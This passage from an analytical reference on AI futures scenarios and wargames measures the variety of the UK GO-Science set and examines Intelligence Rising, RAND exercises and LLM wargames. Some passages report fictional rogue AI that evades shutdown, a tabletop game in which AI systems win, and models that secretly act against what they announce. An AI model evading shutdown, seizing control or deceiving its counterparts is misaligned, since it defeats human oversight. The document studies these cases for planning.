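The UK set is the best answer to the criticism because two pairs of its scenarios keep the technology roughly constant and vary what happens in society. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score, 3 out of 5, and nearly identical descriptions of what AI can do. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, companies hand over whole projects to AI, unemployment rises to recession levels, and only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. Slow Burn and Open Frontier also share a capability score but differ in how widely people use AI and how much harm it does.

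GO-Science describes its approach as deliberately "techno-political" and advises departments to add social effects such as loneliness and job satisfaction themselves. Its scenarios also exclude British government action, so public distrust can't lead to a new British law in them.

You can check any other set by finding two scenarios in which AI is about equally capable and asking what differs. Without such a pair, readers can't tell from the set how much depends on the technology and how much on the response. The European endings partly pass this test, because AI is about as capable in The agent economy as in Silicon blackmail. In the first, a European company builds a competitive model, and four of the five big American firms stay in Europe. In the second, Europe has no good alternative, and the American firms use the threat of leaving to weaken its laws. The endings of Plateau, however,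 depend on whether one huge training run succeeds.

### What the authors reply

*AI 2027* presents its story as a best guess rather than a range of possibilities, which makes it closer to a forecast than to a scenario in the sense used here. Its team argued that writing out one concrete path forced them to notice questions they could have skipped in a vaguer account. They also invited people to write competing scenarios and promised prizes for the best ones. It is therefore unfair to mark the story down for varying only one of the thirteen factors in the table. But the row of "fixed" marks shows that a planner can't use the two endings as a set of scenarios.

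Other authors defend leaving possibilities out on practical grounds. The Centre for Future Generations wanted no more than ten scenarios, so as not to overwhelm its readers, and accepts that grouping the combinations removed some variations. It also added endings while it was writing. The first draft of its Arms Race scenario assumed that competition between states would lead to open conflict. After advisers argued that a long, tense stand-off was just as conceivable, the team wrote both endings. When strong Chinese open models appeared, it added an ending with more developers to the Take-off scenario.

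One of the centre's omissions is harder to defend. It left out worlds in which powerful open models are available but large-scale misuse doesn't follow, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. That is a reasonable way to choose warnings, but it makes the scenarios a poor test of policy. An official who wants to ban open models will find that the ban looks sensible in every scenario with powerful ones, and will learn little about the ban's drawbacks if the misuse never happened.

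Cass-Beggs and da Mota took a similar approach to control in the Canadian scenarios. They made the less advanced AI systems reliably controllable by humans, partly because control seemed more achievable there, and included uncontrollable AI only in the superintelligence scenario. In the UK's Open Frontier scenario, by contrast, AI progress has slowed, but rogue AI systems still gather resources, evade shutdown and cause service outages. A security official who used only the Canadian set would associate loss of control with superintelligence and might not look for it earlier.

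Cass-Beggs and da Mota call their report a starting point and invite readers to change the variables the report left out. Hobbs and colleagues likewise offer a baseline, and refer readers to a separate OECD report on the social and economic factors. These are fair responses to the complaint that a set of scenarios is incomplete, since every set is. But they leave the work to the reader, and a busy department is likely to use the five finished scenarios and ignore the list of 21 variables. For the ministry, the most useful variable on that list is cheaper training, which it could turn into a sixth scenario in an afternoon.

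## Measuring the variety of a scenario set

A sixth scenario about cheap training would obviously make the ministry's set more varied. Calculating variety helps with harder questions, such as which of two published sets to use, or which scenario to add when there is time for only one.

The ministry's two axes fitted into a table of nine squares, so the gaps were easy to see. The UK set of June 2026 has six axes with five points each, giving 15,625 combinations (5⁶), too many to show in a table. GO-Science scored each of its five scenarios on all six axes, and those scores are enough to measure spread and coverage. It published them to describe the scenarios and did not use them to measure variety, so the calculations below are this reference's own.

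| | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow Burn** | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Open Frontier** | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Augmented Growth** | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| **Transformation Economy** | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| **Take-Off** | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score isn't always good. A 5 for distribution means that many companies compete at the frontier and everyone can afford their systems. A 5 for security means that AI does what people intend and causes less harm. A 5 for displacement means that AI replaces large numbers of workers.

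### Spread

The distance between two scenarios is the sum of the differences between their scores on each axis, ignoring minus signs. Slow Burn and Open Frontier differ by 0, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1, so they are 9 apart.

| | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow Burn** | 9 | 9 | 13 | 17 |
| **Open Frontier** | | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| **Augmented Growth** | | | 10 | 14 |
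| **Transformation Economy** | | | | 8 |

The ten distances average 11.6. The closest two scenarios, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, are 8 apart. In both, a few companies dominate, organisations use AI heavily, many people lose their jobs and countries barely cooperate.

The average means little without the highest value it could have. On a single axis, five scenarios differ most when two sit at one end and three at the other. Six of the ten pairs are then 4 points apart and the other four pairs are 0 apart, an average of 2.4. Six axes make 14.4, so the UK set reaches 81% of the maximum (11.6 ÷ 14.4). The same calculation works for any set:

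spread = average distance ÷ (axes × points from end to end × ⌊n²/4⌋ ÷ number of pairs)

Here n is the number of scenarios, and ⌊n²/4⌋ is n²/4 rounded down, which is 6 for five scenarios.

The UK set's 81% is only about two-fifths of the way from the average for random scores to the maximum. Two scores drawn at random from 1 to 5 differ by 1.6 on average, so five scenarios with random scores would average 9.6, or 67% of the maximum.

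A score of 100% isn't a sensible goal either. To reach it, a set of five scenarios needs at least two 1s and two 5s on every axis, so at most one scenario can fall between the extremes on each axis. A set with one scenario at each of the five points of every axis would score 83%, hardly more than the UK set. In *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning*, Seeve and Vilkkumaa (2022) raise the related objection that methods that choose scenarios purely for distance may leave out some positions completely, including ones that the participants thought relevant and plausible.

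A worse flaw of the average is that a set with only two different stories in it can get the highest possible score. If three identical scenarios score 1 on everything and two identical scenarios score 5 on everything, six pairs are 24 apart and four pairs are 0 apart. The average is then 14.4, the maximum for five scenarios.

Scenario diversity analysis, the method Carlsen and colleagues developed, deals with this by also counting the closest pair. Eker and Kwakkel (2018), in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*, give the general formula:

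diversity = (1 − w) × smallest distance + w × average distance

The analyst picks w, the weight on the average, from 0 to 1, and the closest pair gets the remaining weight. With w at 0.5, the UK set scores 9.8 (half of 8 plus half of 11.6), and the set with the copies scores 7.2 (half of 0 plus half of 14.4). The set with the copies scores higher only if w is above about 0.74, so an analyst who reports a diversity score should also report w.

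Analysts also have to choose how to measure distance. Carlsen and colleagues use a weighted Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences, as above, but can multiply each axis by a weight first. Eker and Kwakkel, who were choosing scenarios to test policies on lake pollution, used the Euclidean distance, the straight line between two points. It squares each difference before adding, so one large difference counts for more than several small ones with the same total. The choice hardly matters for the UK set, because both methods put the ten pairs in the same order, except that the Euclidean distance separates pairs that were tied under the other method.

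Neither distance accounts for the scores being only rankings. Moving from 1 to 2 on capability may change the world far more than moving from 1 to 2 on cooperation, yet both count as one step. The scores also leave out causes. Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same capability score, although progress slows for different reasons in the two stories.

### Coverage

If someone shuffled the scores on each axis separately among the five scenarios, the average distance would still be 11.6, because it depends only on which scores appear on each axis. But the stories would be very different. Take-Off might now have very capable AI, excellent security and close cooperation between countries. To find out which positions occur together, a reader has to measure coverage.

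Counting whole combinations is of little use for a small set. Six axes with only a low and a high position each give 64 combinations (2⁶), and five scenarios can include at most five of them. Counting the combinations on each pair of axes is more useful, because plans often fail when two things happen together. For example, the ministry's licensing plan may work if AI is very capable or if it is widely available, but not if it is both.

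Here, a score of 1 or 2 is low, a score of 4 or 5 is high, and a 3 is neither. Any two axes then have four combinations of low and high. For capability and security, Open Frontier is low on both, Slow Burn is low on capability and high on security, and Take-Off is high on capability and low on security. No scenario is high on both, so the set includes three of the four. Six axes make 15 pairs and therefore 60 combinations. For k axes, the number is 2k(k − 1). The table shows how many of the four combinations the UK set includes for each pair.

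| | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Distribution** | | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Security** | | | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Adoption** | | | | 3 | 2 |
| **Displacement** | | | | | 2 |

The total is 34 of 60, or 57%. The set passes the easier test of having at least one low and one high scenario on every axis, so a reader who checked each axis separately would find nothing wrong.

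High capability occurs only in Take-Off, where it comes with low security, low cooperation, low distribution, heavy adoption and heavy job losses. An official who tests a plan against this set will never see very capable AI that is safe, that many companies can build, or that appears while countries are cooperating. If the plan fails in Take-Off, the official can't tell which of the six conditions caused the failure.

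The combinations missing from the set include high capability with low adoption and high capability with low displacement. GO-Science accepts that the first is possible and says it could also mean fewer job losses.

A department that tests its plan against GO-Science's five scenarios one at a time will not test it against a combination such as Take-Off's capability with Slow Burn's adoption. GO-Science could fairly reply that its scenarios aren't mutually exclusive and that the real future will contain elements of each. Someone who knows this can combine the two and work out what would follow, but GO-Science offers the five scenarios, not their combinations, as a common baseline.

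### Six stories that would cover all 60

The five scenarios cannot cover everything, however well their authors choose them. Five scenarios can include every combination for at most four axes, and with six axes they can include at most 57 of the 60. Six scenarios are enough, and this is one way to do it:

| | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
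| **A** | high | low | high | high | high | low |
| **B** | high | high | low | high | low | high |
| **C** | high | low | high | low | low | high |
| **D** | low | high | low | high | high | high |
| **E** | low | high | high | low | high | low |
| **F** | low | low | low | low | low | low |

Story F is low on every axis. Each axis is high in exactly three of the other five stories, and no two axes are high in the same three. For example, capability is high in A, B and C, and security is high in A, C and E.

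Any two axes show all four combinations of high and low. Each axis is high in three of the five stories, and three plus three is more than five, so at least one story is high on both. The two groups of three are the same size but not identical, so each contains a story that the other lacks. One story is therefore high on only the first axis, and another is high on only the second. Story F is low on both, which gives the fourth combination.

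There are ten ways to choose three stories out of five, so the same method would work for up to ten axes with six stories. If the writers score low as 1 and high as 5, the six stories also reach the maximum spread, because each axis has three stories at each end.

The method fills in a table of combinations without checking whether anyone could write a plausible story for each one. C is the future GO-Science acknowledged, in which AI is very capable but people use it little and keep their jobs. E is much harder to write, because AI is weak and little used yet replaces large numbers of workers. Employers might lay people off in the mistaken belief that AI will soon do their work, but a planner could reasonably call this combination implausible and leave it out.

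If the writers give story E a middling displacement score of 3, the six stories still include 59 of the 60 combinations, all except low adoption with high displacement. An auditor could then strike that combination and score the set as 59 out of 59. This is fair as long as someone writes down the reason. Otherwise a team could get a perfect score by declaring every missing combination implausible. Seeve and Vilkkumaa warn that one seemingly inconsistent pair can also rule out an entire scenario that would have been interesting. Giving E a 3 avoids this because it keeps the rest of the story.

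Planners may have other reasons to leave combinations out. Some make no difference to the decision at hand, and others are plausible but would take space from something more important to readers. A coverage of 57% therefore does not prove that the UK set is bad. It means that 26 combinations are missing, and a reader can ask whether the planners left each one out on purpose.

### The score depends on the axes

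These numbers all assume that GO-Science's six axes are the right ones. Two of the questions in the previous section's table were whether someone can train a leading model cheaply and whether a developer outside the United States takes a clear lead. The answers to both are the same in all five UK scenarios, so adding the questions as two more five-point axes leaves the average distance at 11.6. But the maximum rises from 14.4 to 19.2 (8 × 2.4), so the spread of the same five scenarios falls from 81% to 60%.

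Coverage falls less when the two extra axes are added. Eight axes have 112 possible pairs of values from different axes, and the five scenarios include 59 of them, or 53%. Coverage still counts the pairs that combine expensive training with both low and high values of every other axis. A reader who looked only at coverage might miss how much the two extra axes matter.

Harvest and Nightfall, the two invented stories that diverge only at the committee's vote, are the extreme case. Scored only on their endings, they reach 100% of the maximum spread. Adding their six shared premises as axes lowers this to 14%, because they then differ on only one axis out of seven.

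Whoever chooses the axes can therefore get almost any score they like. A team can raise its score by using only the factors it deliberately varied, as most teams would do anyway without meaning to mislead, and a critic can lower it by adding factors that the scenarios hold fixed. The remedy is to take the axes from a list that someone else made for another purpose, and to settle on them before scoring anything. The search for fixed assumptions has to come first, because the score can't reflect an axis that isn't on the list.

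The right axes also depend on the plan. The ministry's licensing plan depends mostly on who can build powerful AI and how safe it is, so the ministry might compare scenarios only on distribution and security. On those two axes, Slow Burn and Augmented Growth are just 1 apart, although they are 9 apart on all six. Testing the plan against both would nearly repeat the same test. A health department concerned with jobs and adoption would find the same two scenarios 4 apart on those axes. The weights in the general formula account for this difference. The ministry would give distribution and security a weight of 1 and every other axis a weight of 0.

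### Large collections with many near-copies

Five stories are few enough to compare by hand. Climate researchers have databases of hundreds of scenarios, which they use to calculate statistics such as the typical year in which emissions reach zero. They call such a database an "ensemble of opportunity" because it contains whatever modelling teams happened to submit. If one team submits 20 versions of the same scenario, that scenario counts 20 times in the statistics.

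The IPCC used to deal with this case by case. For its 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, it left 13 scenarios from one modelling group out of some of its statistics because their emissions were almost identical. Beath, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles*, replaced this yes-or-no decision with a sliding scale. They give each scenario a weight that depends on how relevant it is to the question, how good it is and how much it resembles the others:

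weight = relevance × quality ÷ D

D measures how crowded the neighbourhood is. For a single variable, such as carbon dioxide emissions:

D = 1 + the sum, over every other scenario, of exp(−S² ÷ σ²)

S is the distance between the two scenarios' curves over time, and σ, the radius of similarity, sets how close two scenarios must be to count as near-copies. If a scenario has an exact copy, S is 0, the exponential is 1, D is 2, and each of the two gets a weight of 0.5. At a distance of exactly σ, the exponential is 0.37 and each gets a weight of 0.73. At twice that distance, each gets 0.98. With several variables, the method calculates the exponential for each one and takes a weighted average.

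In the earlier set with three copies of one story and two of another, each of the three would get a weight of one third and each of the two a weight of one half. The weights add up to 2, the number of different stories in the set, whereas the average distance gave that set the highest possible score.

Beath and colleagues started with 15 variables in four groups: emissions, the economy, energy and methods of cutting emissions. Many of the variables rise and fall together, so using all 15 would have penalised two similar scenarios several times for the same similarity. They therefore kept eight variables that represented the rest. The axes used to compare AI scenarios need the same check. In the UK set, capability, adoption and displacement mostly rise together, so two scenarios that are close on one will usually be close on all three.

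They based σ on how much different models disagree when running the same scenario. Two scenarios closer than that are hard to tell apart in practice.

Among 97 scenarios that keep warming to about 1.5°C, the new weights moved the median year for reaching net-zero greenhouse gas emissions from 2098 to 2088. Many other results hardly changed, and the median year for net-zero carbon dioxide moved by no more than a year. The shift to an earlier date for greenhouse gases held under a range of settings, although the new median depended more heavily on which projects were in the database. As an example of what the method catches, the five lowest-ranked scenarios in another group all came from one model and differed by steps of 50 billion tonnes in the amount of carbon dioxide they allowed over the century.

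Beath and colleagues describe several limits of the method. Two nearly identical scenarios from different models may be independent evidence for the same conclusion, and down-weighting them would discard that evidence. Giving unusual scenarios more weight could encourage people to write unrealistic ones. Someone with a preferred conclusion could choose the variables and the radius to suit it. Reweighting also can't identify or add outcomes that appear in none of the submitted scenarios.

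The last of these matters most for AI. Someone could pool the 26 stories from the five AI sets, score them on common axes and use these weights to avoid counting shared storylines several times. But none of the 26 has cheap training, so the reweighted pool would have none either. The weights would also need a value for σ, and there are no repeated model runs of an AI story to estimate it from. The closest equivalent is to have two people score the same story and measure how much they disagree.

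### A second reader and other cut-off points

Even for a single set, it is worth having a second reader score every scenario from the stories and the definitions of 1 and 5, without seeing the published scores. The analyst can then repeat the calculations with the second reader's scores.

Small scoring disagreements barely affect spread. If one score moves by one point, four of the ten distances change by 1 each, so the average changes by at most 0.4 and the result by less than three percentage points. Coverage is more sensitive, because changing a 3 to a 2 can add up to five new combinations, one with each of the other axes, and raise coverage by up to eight percentage points.

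The UK report contains an accidental example, because Slow Burn scores 3 for distribution in its own chapter and 2 in the annex. Using the 2 leaves the average distance unchanged at 11.6, because Slow Burn moves closer to two scenarios and further from the other two. But coverage rises from 34 to 37, since Slow Burn is now a low-distribution world with weak AI, little use of it and few job losses. The written descriptions of the charts also differ from the headings. One puts Slow Burn's security at about 5, while the heading has 4, but both count as high, so coverage doesn't change.

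Two readers who agree may share the same assumptions. Aalto, Kuosa and Stucki (2025), in *Generating sets of diverse and plausible scenarios through approximated multivariate normal distributions*, warn that measures of agreement between coders can suffer from collective bias. The second reader should therefore come from outside the group that wrote the scenarios, and preferably from outside AI policy. A labour economist and an AI researcher may disagree about what "high displacement" means, and it is better to find that out before a minister relies on the score.

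Aalto and colleagues also point out that dividing a factor into levels can be fairly arbitrary. Calling 1 and 2 low and 4 and 5 high is only one of several reasonable choices, and the results differ a great deal between them.

| Cut-off points | Combinations included | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Only 1 is low, only 5 is high | 14 of 60 | 23% |
| 1–2 low, 4–5 high, 3 is neither | 34 of 60 | 57% |
| 1–3 low, 4–5 high | 47 of 60 | 78% |
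| 1–2 low, 3–5 high | 48 of 60 | 80% |

Coverage of the same five scenarios ranges from 23% to 80% depending on the cut-off points, so any coverage figure should be reported with them. For the same reason, two sets are comparable only if the same person scores both with the same rules. The selection method in *Choosing diverse sets of plausible scenarios* (Lord, Helfgott and Vervoort, 2015) accounts for this kind of uncertainty by looking for sets that stay diverse when people frame the factors differently.

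The list of missing combinations is more dependable than the percentage. High capability with high security, for example, is missing under most of the cut-offs but appears once a 3 counts as high, because of Augmented Growth. A reader could reasonably say that the set covers it in a mild form. Four combinations are missing whichever row of the table you use:

- high capability with low adoption
- low security with high cooperation
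- high displacement with high cooperation
- low adoption with high displacement

A planner might rightly leave out only the fourth. GO-Science grants that the first is possible. Low security with high cooperation is easy to imagine, since a frightening accident would give governments a good reason to start talking, and roughly this happens in the Centre for Future Generations' Diplomacy scenario. Nothing obvious rules out mass job losses while countries agree on standards for AI, either.

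A team with time for one more story can choose it from the original list of 26 missing combinations. A single story can include at most 11 of them. One story that includes 11 has very capable AI that many companies can build and nobody can fully control, governments that cooperate because they are alarmed, and a public that mostly refuses to use the AI, which keeps job losses low. With scores of 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 and 5, this story would raise the UK set's coverage from 57% to 75% and its spread from 81% to 86%. It would also give the ministry a scenario in which powerful models are widely available, where its licensing plan is most likely to fail.

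## Whether repeated AI wargames explore different outcomes

The ministry could run a wargame and let the players' moves produce the extra scenarios, rather than writing them all itself. Forty runs would produce forty different stories, eight times as many as the ministry has now.

But the forty runs would all start from the same situation and use the same roles and rules. The same few people would probably decide what happens after each move, and most of the players would come from the same circles. These are fixed assumptions, like the giant data centres in the ministry's five stories. Only the players' decisions and the dice would change from one run to the next.

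Pollsters have a similar problem. Asking 43 members of one extended family how they will vote reveals much less about the country than asking 43 strangers. Statisticians therefore work out how many independent answers a group of similar ones is worth, and the same formula works for wargames:

independent games = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × s)

Here n is the number of runs, and s is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from how people design a game rather than from what happens in a particular run. If s is 30%, then 43 runs of one game are worth about three runs of separately designed games (43 ÷ (1 + 42 × 0.3) ≈ 3.2). More runs would hardly help, because any number of runs of one game is worth at most about 3.3 runs of separately designed games (1 ÷ 0.3). The 30% is illustrative, and nobody seems to have measured the real share for AI games.

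### The 43 games of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to build advanced AI, is a good case to examine because Gruetzemacher and colleagues published both its rules and its recurring storylines.

Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft or Tencent. In each turn, which covers two years, a team chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and decides how to use its research capacity. The teams choose without seeing each other's moves and can keep some of their own secret. The facilitator works out all the results at once, using scores for each team's budget, diplomatic influence, military strength and cyber strength.

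Research in the game follows a fixed technology tree, a chart of which advances lead to which. It has two lanes, one for AI that models language and the world and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Both lead towards a fourth level, "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Players can advance quickly, slowly or not at all, but in every game the fourth level exists and this kind of research leads to it.

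The designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, because they wanted to surprise players and because a short timeline meant that world politics would still look familiar at the end. They later found the game's pace more accurate than their earlier expectations. But all 43 games were still based on much the same view of how AI develops.

Three facilitators ran the games. Shahar Avin took part in 20, James Fox in 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher in 15, and some games had more than one of them. All three helped design the game and write the paper, and they describe themselves as similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. They acknowledge that people who both design and run a game can steer its stories. They also regularly shared lessons with each other, so their impressions are not independent. A fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had facilitated none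 of the games, led the session in which they pooled what they remembered.

Most players were already interested in AI. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked on AI development or governance or were training to. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often worry about AI risk. Groups mostly heard about the game by word of mouth. Of the 35 games with a listed country, 21 were for groups in the UK, seven in the United States, six elsewhere in Europe and one in Singapore. None was for a group in China, although every game needed someone to play the Chinese government. The facilitators noticed that many players were more comfortable playing Western roles, and that even Americans found it hard to switch between a Democratic and a Republican president.

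The facilitators filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. They also wrote reports for clients after about a quarter of the games, but for many of the others they had to rely on memory. They therefore report that something happened "often" or "in quite a few games", and seldom give a count.

### Storylines and the rules that could produce them

Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the recurring storylines beside the relevant parts of the game, so it is fairly easy to see where a rule or a facilitator's habit might have helped produce them.

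| Recurring storyline | What could produce it |
|---|---|
| Countries agree to slow AI down, and someone breaks the agreement | The facilitator secretly asks each party whether it will comply or defect |
| Global stability falls from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn | New AI products bring ready-made problems, which lower stability unless players deal with them |
| American elections disrupt long-term plans | Every second turn, a dice roll adjusted for recent events decides the presidential election |
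| China can nationalise its AI companies, and the United States struggles to | The American team has to pass extra checks that stand for Congress or the courts |
| Several teams reach the most advanced AI on the last turn | The facilitator can announce a breakthrough that every team may use |

Suppose four teams sign a treaty, and each independently has a 30% chance of answering "defect" when the facilitator asks. The chance that at least one defects is 76% (1 − 0.7^4), so treaties would usually fail even though each team usually keeps its word. Real governments can cheat too, but no one privately asks each of them whether they want to. The facilitators do tell teams how hard it would be to cheat, based on how much effort went into checking compliance, so a well-designed treaty is more likely to hold.

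Stability falls partly because the designers set the game up so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early. A government team has two policy actions per turn, which it may also need for elections, spies and Taiwan. Being overwhelmed in the game is useful experience for a minister, but it can't show how likely real governments are to be overwhelmed.

The election rule is realistic, since the United States holds a presidential election every four years, but the game has no comparable event for China, such as a struggle over who succeeds the leader. The facilitators then found that China behaved more consistently than the United States. They also found that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually damaged trust and tended to end badly, but most of the players deciding how that president behaved were in Europe.

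Some storylines are harder to trace to the rules. The players representing China and its technology company spent most of their turns planning together, although the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams and nobody had told them to cooperate. Players also resisted the idea that one company could grow rich enough to control the future. That resistance came from the players themselves, and may reflect good judgement or a lack of imagination. Even a rule that could produce a storyline may not have done so. To find out, the facilitators would have to drop the rule for some runs and see whether the storyline disappeared.

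In 2023 they added a second tree, which lists policies for governing AI, but they left games that used it out of the 43. They could have compared those games with the 43 to see which storylines still occur when the rules change.

The endings can also make the games look more varied than they are. In most games, a dice roll decides whether the most advanced AI is safe, and so whether humanity flourishes or suffers a catastrophe. Two games with the same history can therefore end in opposite ways, as Harvest and Nightfall do after the committee's vote.

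### What zero out of 43 can show

No team in any of the 43 games delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns. The facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game, and many players knew the arguments for delay.

If teams delayed in 7% of games, the chance of seeing no delay in 43 games would be about 4% (0.93^43), so rates much above 7% are hard to reconcile with the result. A shortcut for events that never occurred in n trials, dividing 3 by n, gives almost the same limit (3 ÷ 43 = 7%). If the facilitators offered the choice in only 40 games, the limit is 7.5%. The result depends partly on the facilitators' memories, but they would probably remember a team that refused to launch.

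The 7% applies only to this game and to players like these. The rules include victory conditions, and a team that reaches the most advanced AI on the last turn has no later turn in which to benefit from waiting. A real company could launch the following month instead. The dice also give a team that has neglected safety some chance of avoiding the consequences.

The players could bias the result in either direction. Someone who worries about AI risk might act more carefully than a real chief executive would, or might play the executive as reckless because they fear recklessness. Running more games with the same kind of player wouldn't show which way the results are biased.

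The finding that no team delayed applies only to one decision at the end of the game. In some of the 43 games, players paused AI development earlier, before anyone had reached the top of the tree, and the facilitators say this often prevented a catastrophe. The games therefore contradict the broader claim that nobody will ever slow down.

### RAND's Day After exercises

The think tank RAND runs a series of AI exercises called "Day After". About a year into the series, Girven, who works on it, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per two-hour run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page now reports hundreds of simulations.

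Players usually act as members of the US National Security Council. An expert briefs them on a crisis, and a facilitator leads a discussion of what the president should do. The crisis then changes for a second turn, with a new briefing and discussion. RAND writes both turns in advance, so the second is the same whatever the group recommends in the first. Players can disagree about how to respond, but they can't change what happens, so these exercises are closer to discussions of a fixed story than to wargames in which moves have consequences.

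Four published accounts cover 23 runs. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a race between China and the United States. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a huge cyberattack. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers an AI-designed virus. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in which officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members.

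| Scenario | Runs | Participants | What every group faced | What participants disagreed about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | Designed for 10–16 a run | China starts a $200 billion programme to build human-level AI within a year, then a US company says it has already done so and asks for help | Whether being first brings a lasting advantage, and whether to race or seek a deal with China |
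| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 50 | A cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, then investigators blame AI agents that nobody controls | Whom to blame in the first turn, and what to ask of the public |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | 119 | An AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while others race to build similar weapons | Whether to restrict AI models or go after the people who misuse them |
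| European exercises | 3 | 15–20 a run | Criminals exploit a model that the government helped to fund, then a free rival appears with few safeguards | Whether to share intelligence widely or only with close allies |

The organisers learned quite a lot about how officials reason. In Two Moonshots, participants who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or slow China's. Those who worried more about safety would give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Everyone had heard the same briefing, so the disagreement didn't come from the script.

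Other findings follow more directly from the scenario. Smith and colleagues conclude that the government needs to be able to trace a cyberattack quickly, because players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. But the scenario hides the culprit during the first turn and includes the question of whom to blame. In all three European countries, participants discussed how to act against a national AI champion. They could hardly have avoided the subject, because their government had paid for the model in the scenario. Three cabinets raising the same problem is therefore weak evidence that it would arise in a different crisis.

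The four Robot Insurgency groups had quite different members. All 11 people in the last group were current or former government officials, while only one of the 12 in the third was. Smith and colleagues report that the public's reaction came up in two of the runs and secure communications in one, but they don't say which groups raised them. They also made small changes to the scenario between runs to sharpen the discussion. This probably improved the later runs, but a difference between two groups could now come from the people or from the changes to the scenario.

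Future runs may let players trace the attack quickly, which would make a better comparison. If uncertainty about the culprit is what divides people, those groups should agree sooner.

The European scenario would be the most useful of the four to the ministry. Its second turn introduces a model that anyone can download, which Shamir and colleagues say removed the leverage governments had in the first turn. A licensing plan would face much the same problem.

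### Games in which a premise changed

One participant in a tabletop exercise from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has described playing it twice with different premises. In the first game, the American government was far more alarmed about AI, and more competent, than the participant expects in reality. It led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the second game, the Chinese government was the alarmed and competent one, and the AI systems won easily.

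According to the participant, other countries will accept a deal the United States proposes because it has more computing power and influence. China had little to offer an American government that wanted to keep going. Even economic partners such as Brazil were afraid to back China's proposal. The game also began only about nine months before superintelligence arrived, which left China little time.

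This account comes from one participant and covers one run of each version. In the second game, the player acting as the AI systems drew the systems' goals from a range that included harmful and harmless ones, so the draw may explain part of the result. Another person involved thought China could have played more boldly. Changing that one premise still seems to have changed the winner, and the organisers could test this by playing each version several more times.

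Wargames are easier to repeat when the players are language models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games. In each turn, each side predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement.

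In scenarios without a deadline, Claude won all six of its games against other models, and GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games. In scenarios with a deadline, Claude won two of six and GPT-5.2 won six of eight. Under a deadline, GPT-5.2 was prepared to launch a strategic nuclear attack, but anyone who had run only the open-ended games would have called it passive.

Payne's seven scenarios varied in what was at stake, from an alliance's credibility to a regime's survival, as well as in whether they had a deadline. To separate the effects, Payne would have to run the same scenario with and without a deadline.

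No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw in any of the 21 games, even under heavy pressure. That result is compatible with a true rate of such choices of up to about 14% (3 ÷ 21), and it applies only to these three models in these crises. It is weak evidence about human leaders, who have backed down in nuclear crises. Payne argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers check them against what they know about human reasoning.

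Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran a check of that kind in *Human vs. Machine*, with many more human players than most wargames have. They divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams and gave them a crisis near Taiwan, in which an American naval force faces a large number of small Chinese vessels. They randomly varied three premises: how accurate a new AI weapon was, how well its crew had trained, and whether China wanted to escalate after the weapon killed Chinese sailors by mistake. Each team chose from a fixed list of 21 actions over two moves.

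Only China's attitude had a detectable effect on what the human teams did. The other two premises may still matter, because the experiment could easily miss smaller effects. With 24 teams per version of a premise, an action that half the teams would normally choose has to become about 28 percentage points more or less common to stand out from chance. What teams did in the first move also didn't change the situation in the second, so the experiment shows how premises affect decisions but not where those decisions lead.

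Lamparth and colleagues then had three OpenAI models simulate the same teams. For about half of the 21 actions, the models' choices did not differ significantly from the experts', but the newest model, GPT-4o, matched the experts on only nine. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. The simulated team members also agreed with one another far too readily. Newer models may be better at this. But if a model plays a pacifist and a sociopath the same way, an organiser can run many games with different invented players and still have only one type of player.

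### A test for wargame variety

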